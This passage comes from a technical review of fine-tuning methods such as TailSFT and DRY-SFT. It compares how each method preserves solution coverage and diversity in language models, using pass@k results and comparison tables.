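Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues (*TailSFT*, 2026) suspect that SFT loses coverage because it keeps training on examples the model has already learned. TailSFT records the loss on each example before training. At every step, it skips the examples in the batch whose loss has fallen most since then.

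In the theoretical version, an answer stops contributing once its probability reaches a chosen multiple of its starting value. If the base model factors correctly with probability 0.3 and uses the formula correctly with probability 0.1, a multiple of 2.5 gives 0.75 and 0.25, the same as the filtered model. Ordinary SFT on one example of each method would push both probabilities toward 0.5. With the best choice of multiple, this rule provably covers the filtered model at least as well as ordinary SFT does.

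On Olmo 3 7B, TailSFT had higher pass@16 than ordinary SFT in 15 of 18 combinations of training data and benchmark, while pass@1 was higher in nine and lower in nine. The largest pass@16 gain was from 24.2% to 41.0%, on a task about predicting a program's output. Pass@1 also rose on that task, from 4.2% to 13.2%, so better accuracy explains much of the gain. In ten combinations, the two methods' pass@1 differed by less than one point, and TailSFT still had higher pass@16 in eight of these, by 0.8 to 4.1 points.

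The added coverage also helped later RL. After GRPO, the models that started from TailSFT had higher pass@1 in all five comparisons, by 1.2 to 3.9 points, although in the three coding comparisons their pass@1 was lower before GRPO. This supports the view that SFT can remove solutions that RL would otherwise reinforce.

DRY-SFT, the method of Fithian and colleagues described earlier, trains a model on solutions that it wrote with its own previous attempts in view. It raised pass@100 by 10.8 to 12.5 points, while another published method for encouraging variety, adding random numbers to the training prompts, changed pass@100 by only −2.4 to +2.5 points. DRY-SFT also worked on problems outside its training data, with gains of 6.8 to 17.3 points when Fithian and colleagues trained on half of each benchmark and tested on the other half.

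The cost in pass@1 depends on how many successive solutions the model writes for each problem. This table comes from a separate set of runs and shows changes in percentage points:

| Solutions per problem | HumanEval+, pass@1 / pass@100 | MBPP+, pass@1 / pass@100 | DS-1000, pass@1 / pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.8 / +7.9 | +0.9 / +10.2 | −4.6 / +10.1 |
| 5 | −1.7 / +10.4 | −2.6 / +12.3 | −6.8 / +10.9 |
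| 10 | −3.1 / +9.3 | −4.4 / +9.9 | −7.4 / +8.0 |

With two solutions per problem, the changes in pass@1 on HumanEval+ and MBPP+ were within the margin of error, so most of the coverage gain came without a measurable drop in pass@1. On DS-1000, a set of data-science problems, pass@1 fell measurably at every setting.

Fithian and colleagues also checked whether a higher temperature could do the same. The original model's pass@100 on HumanEval+ peaked at 91.0% at a temperature of 2.6, while DRY-SFT reached 96.0%. The confidence intervals overlap, so the difference in coverage is uncertain. The difference in variety is clearer. The syntax trees of passing programs were 0.18 apart on average at that temperature and 0.26 apart after DRY-SFT. A higher temperature can therefore recover much of the coverage, but the correct programs are less varied.

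### What the methods preserve

These methods all aim at coverage or diversity, but they preserve different things:

| Method | What it mainly preserves or adds | Coverage gain at similar pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| α-DPG | The base model's odds among right answers | Modest and uncertain in Lean |
| Unlikeliness reward | Rarer right answers | About the same as α-DPG in Lean |
| Pass@k training | Correct mass on hard problems | Larger than an entropy bonus gives |
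| GEM | Randomness in general | Mixed across studies |
| TailSFT | Correct mass on problems the base model can solve | Usually 1 to 4 points of pass@16 |
| DRY-SFT | Variety among right answers | 8 to 10 points of pass@100 on two of three benchmarks |

MARA is designed to increase variety among right answers, and the rehearsal method of Li et al. is designed to preserve the initial model's solutions. Only DRY-SFT has been shown in measurements to increase variety when only right answers are counted.

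GEM is the only method here with results on models as large as 70 billion parameters, and the other figures in this section come from language models with 3 to 9 billion. The Lean comparison used one starting model and one test set, and Fithian and colleagues tested DRY-SFT only on code. They suggest following DRY-SFT with RL, which would show whether RL makes the new solutions more reliable or narrows the model to a few of them again.
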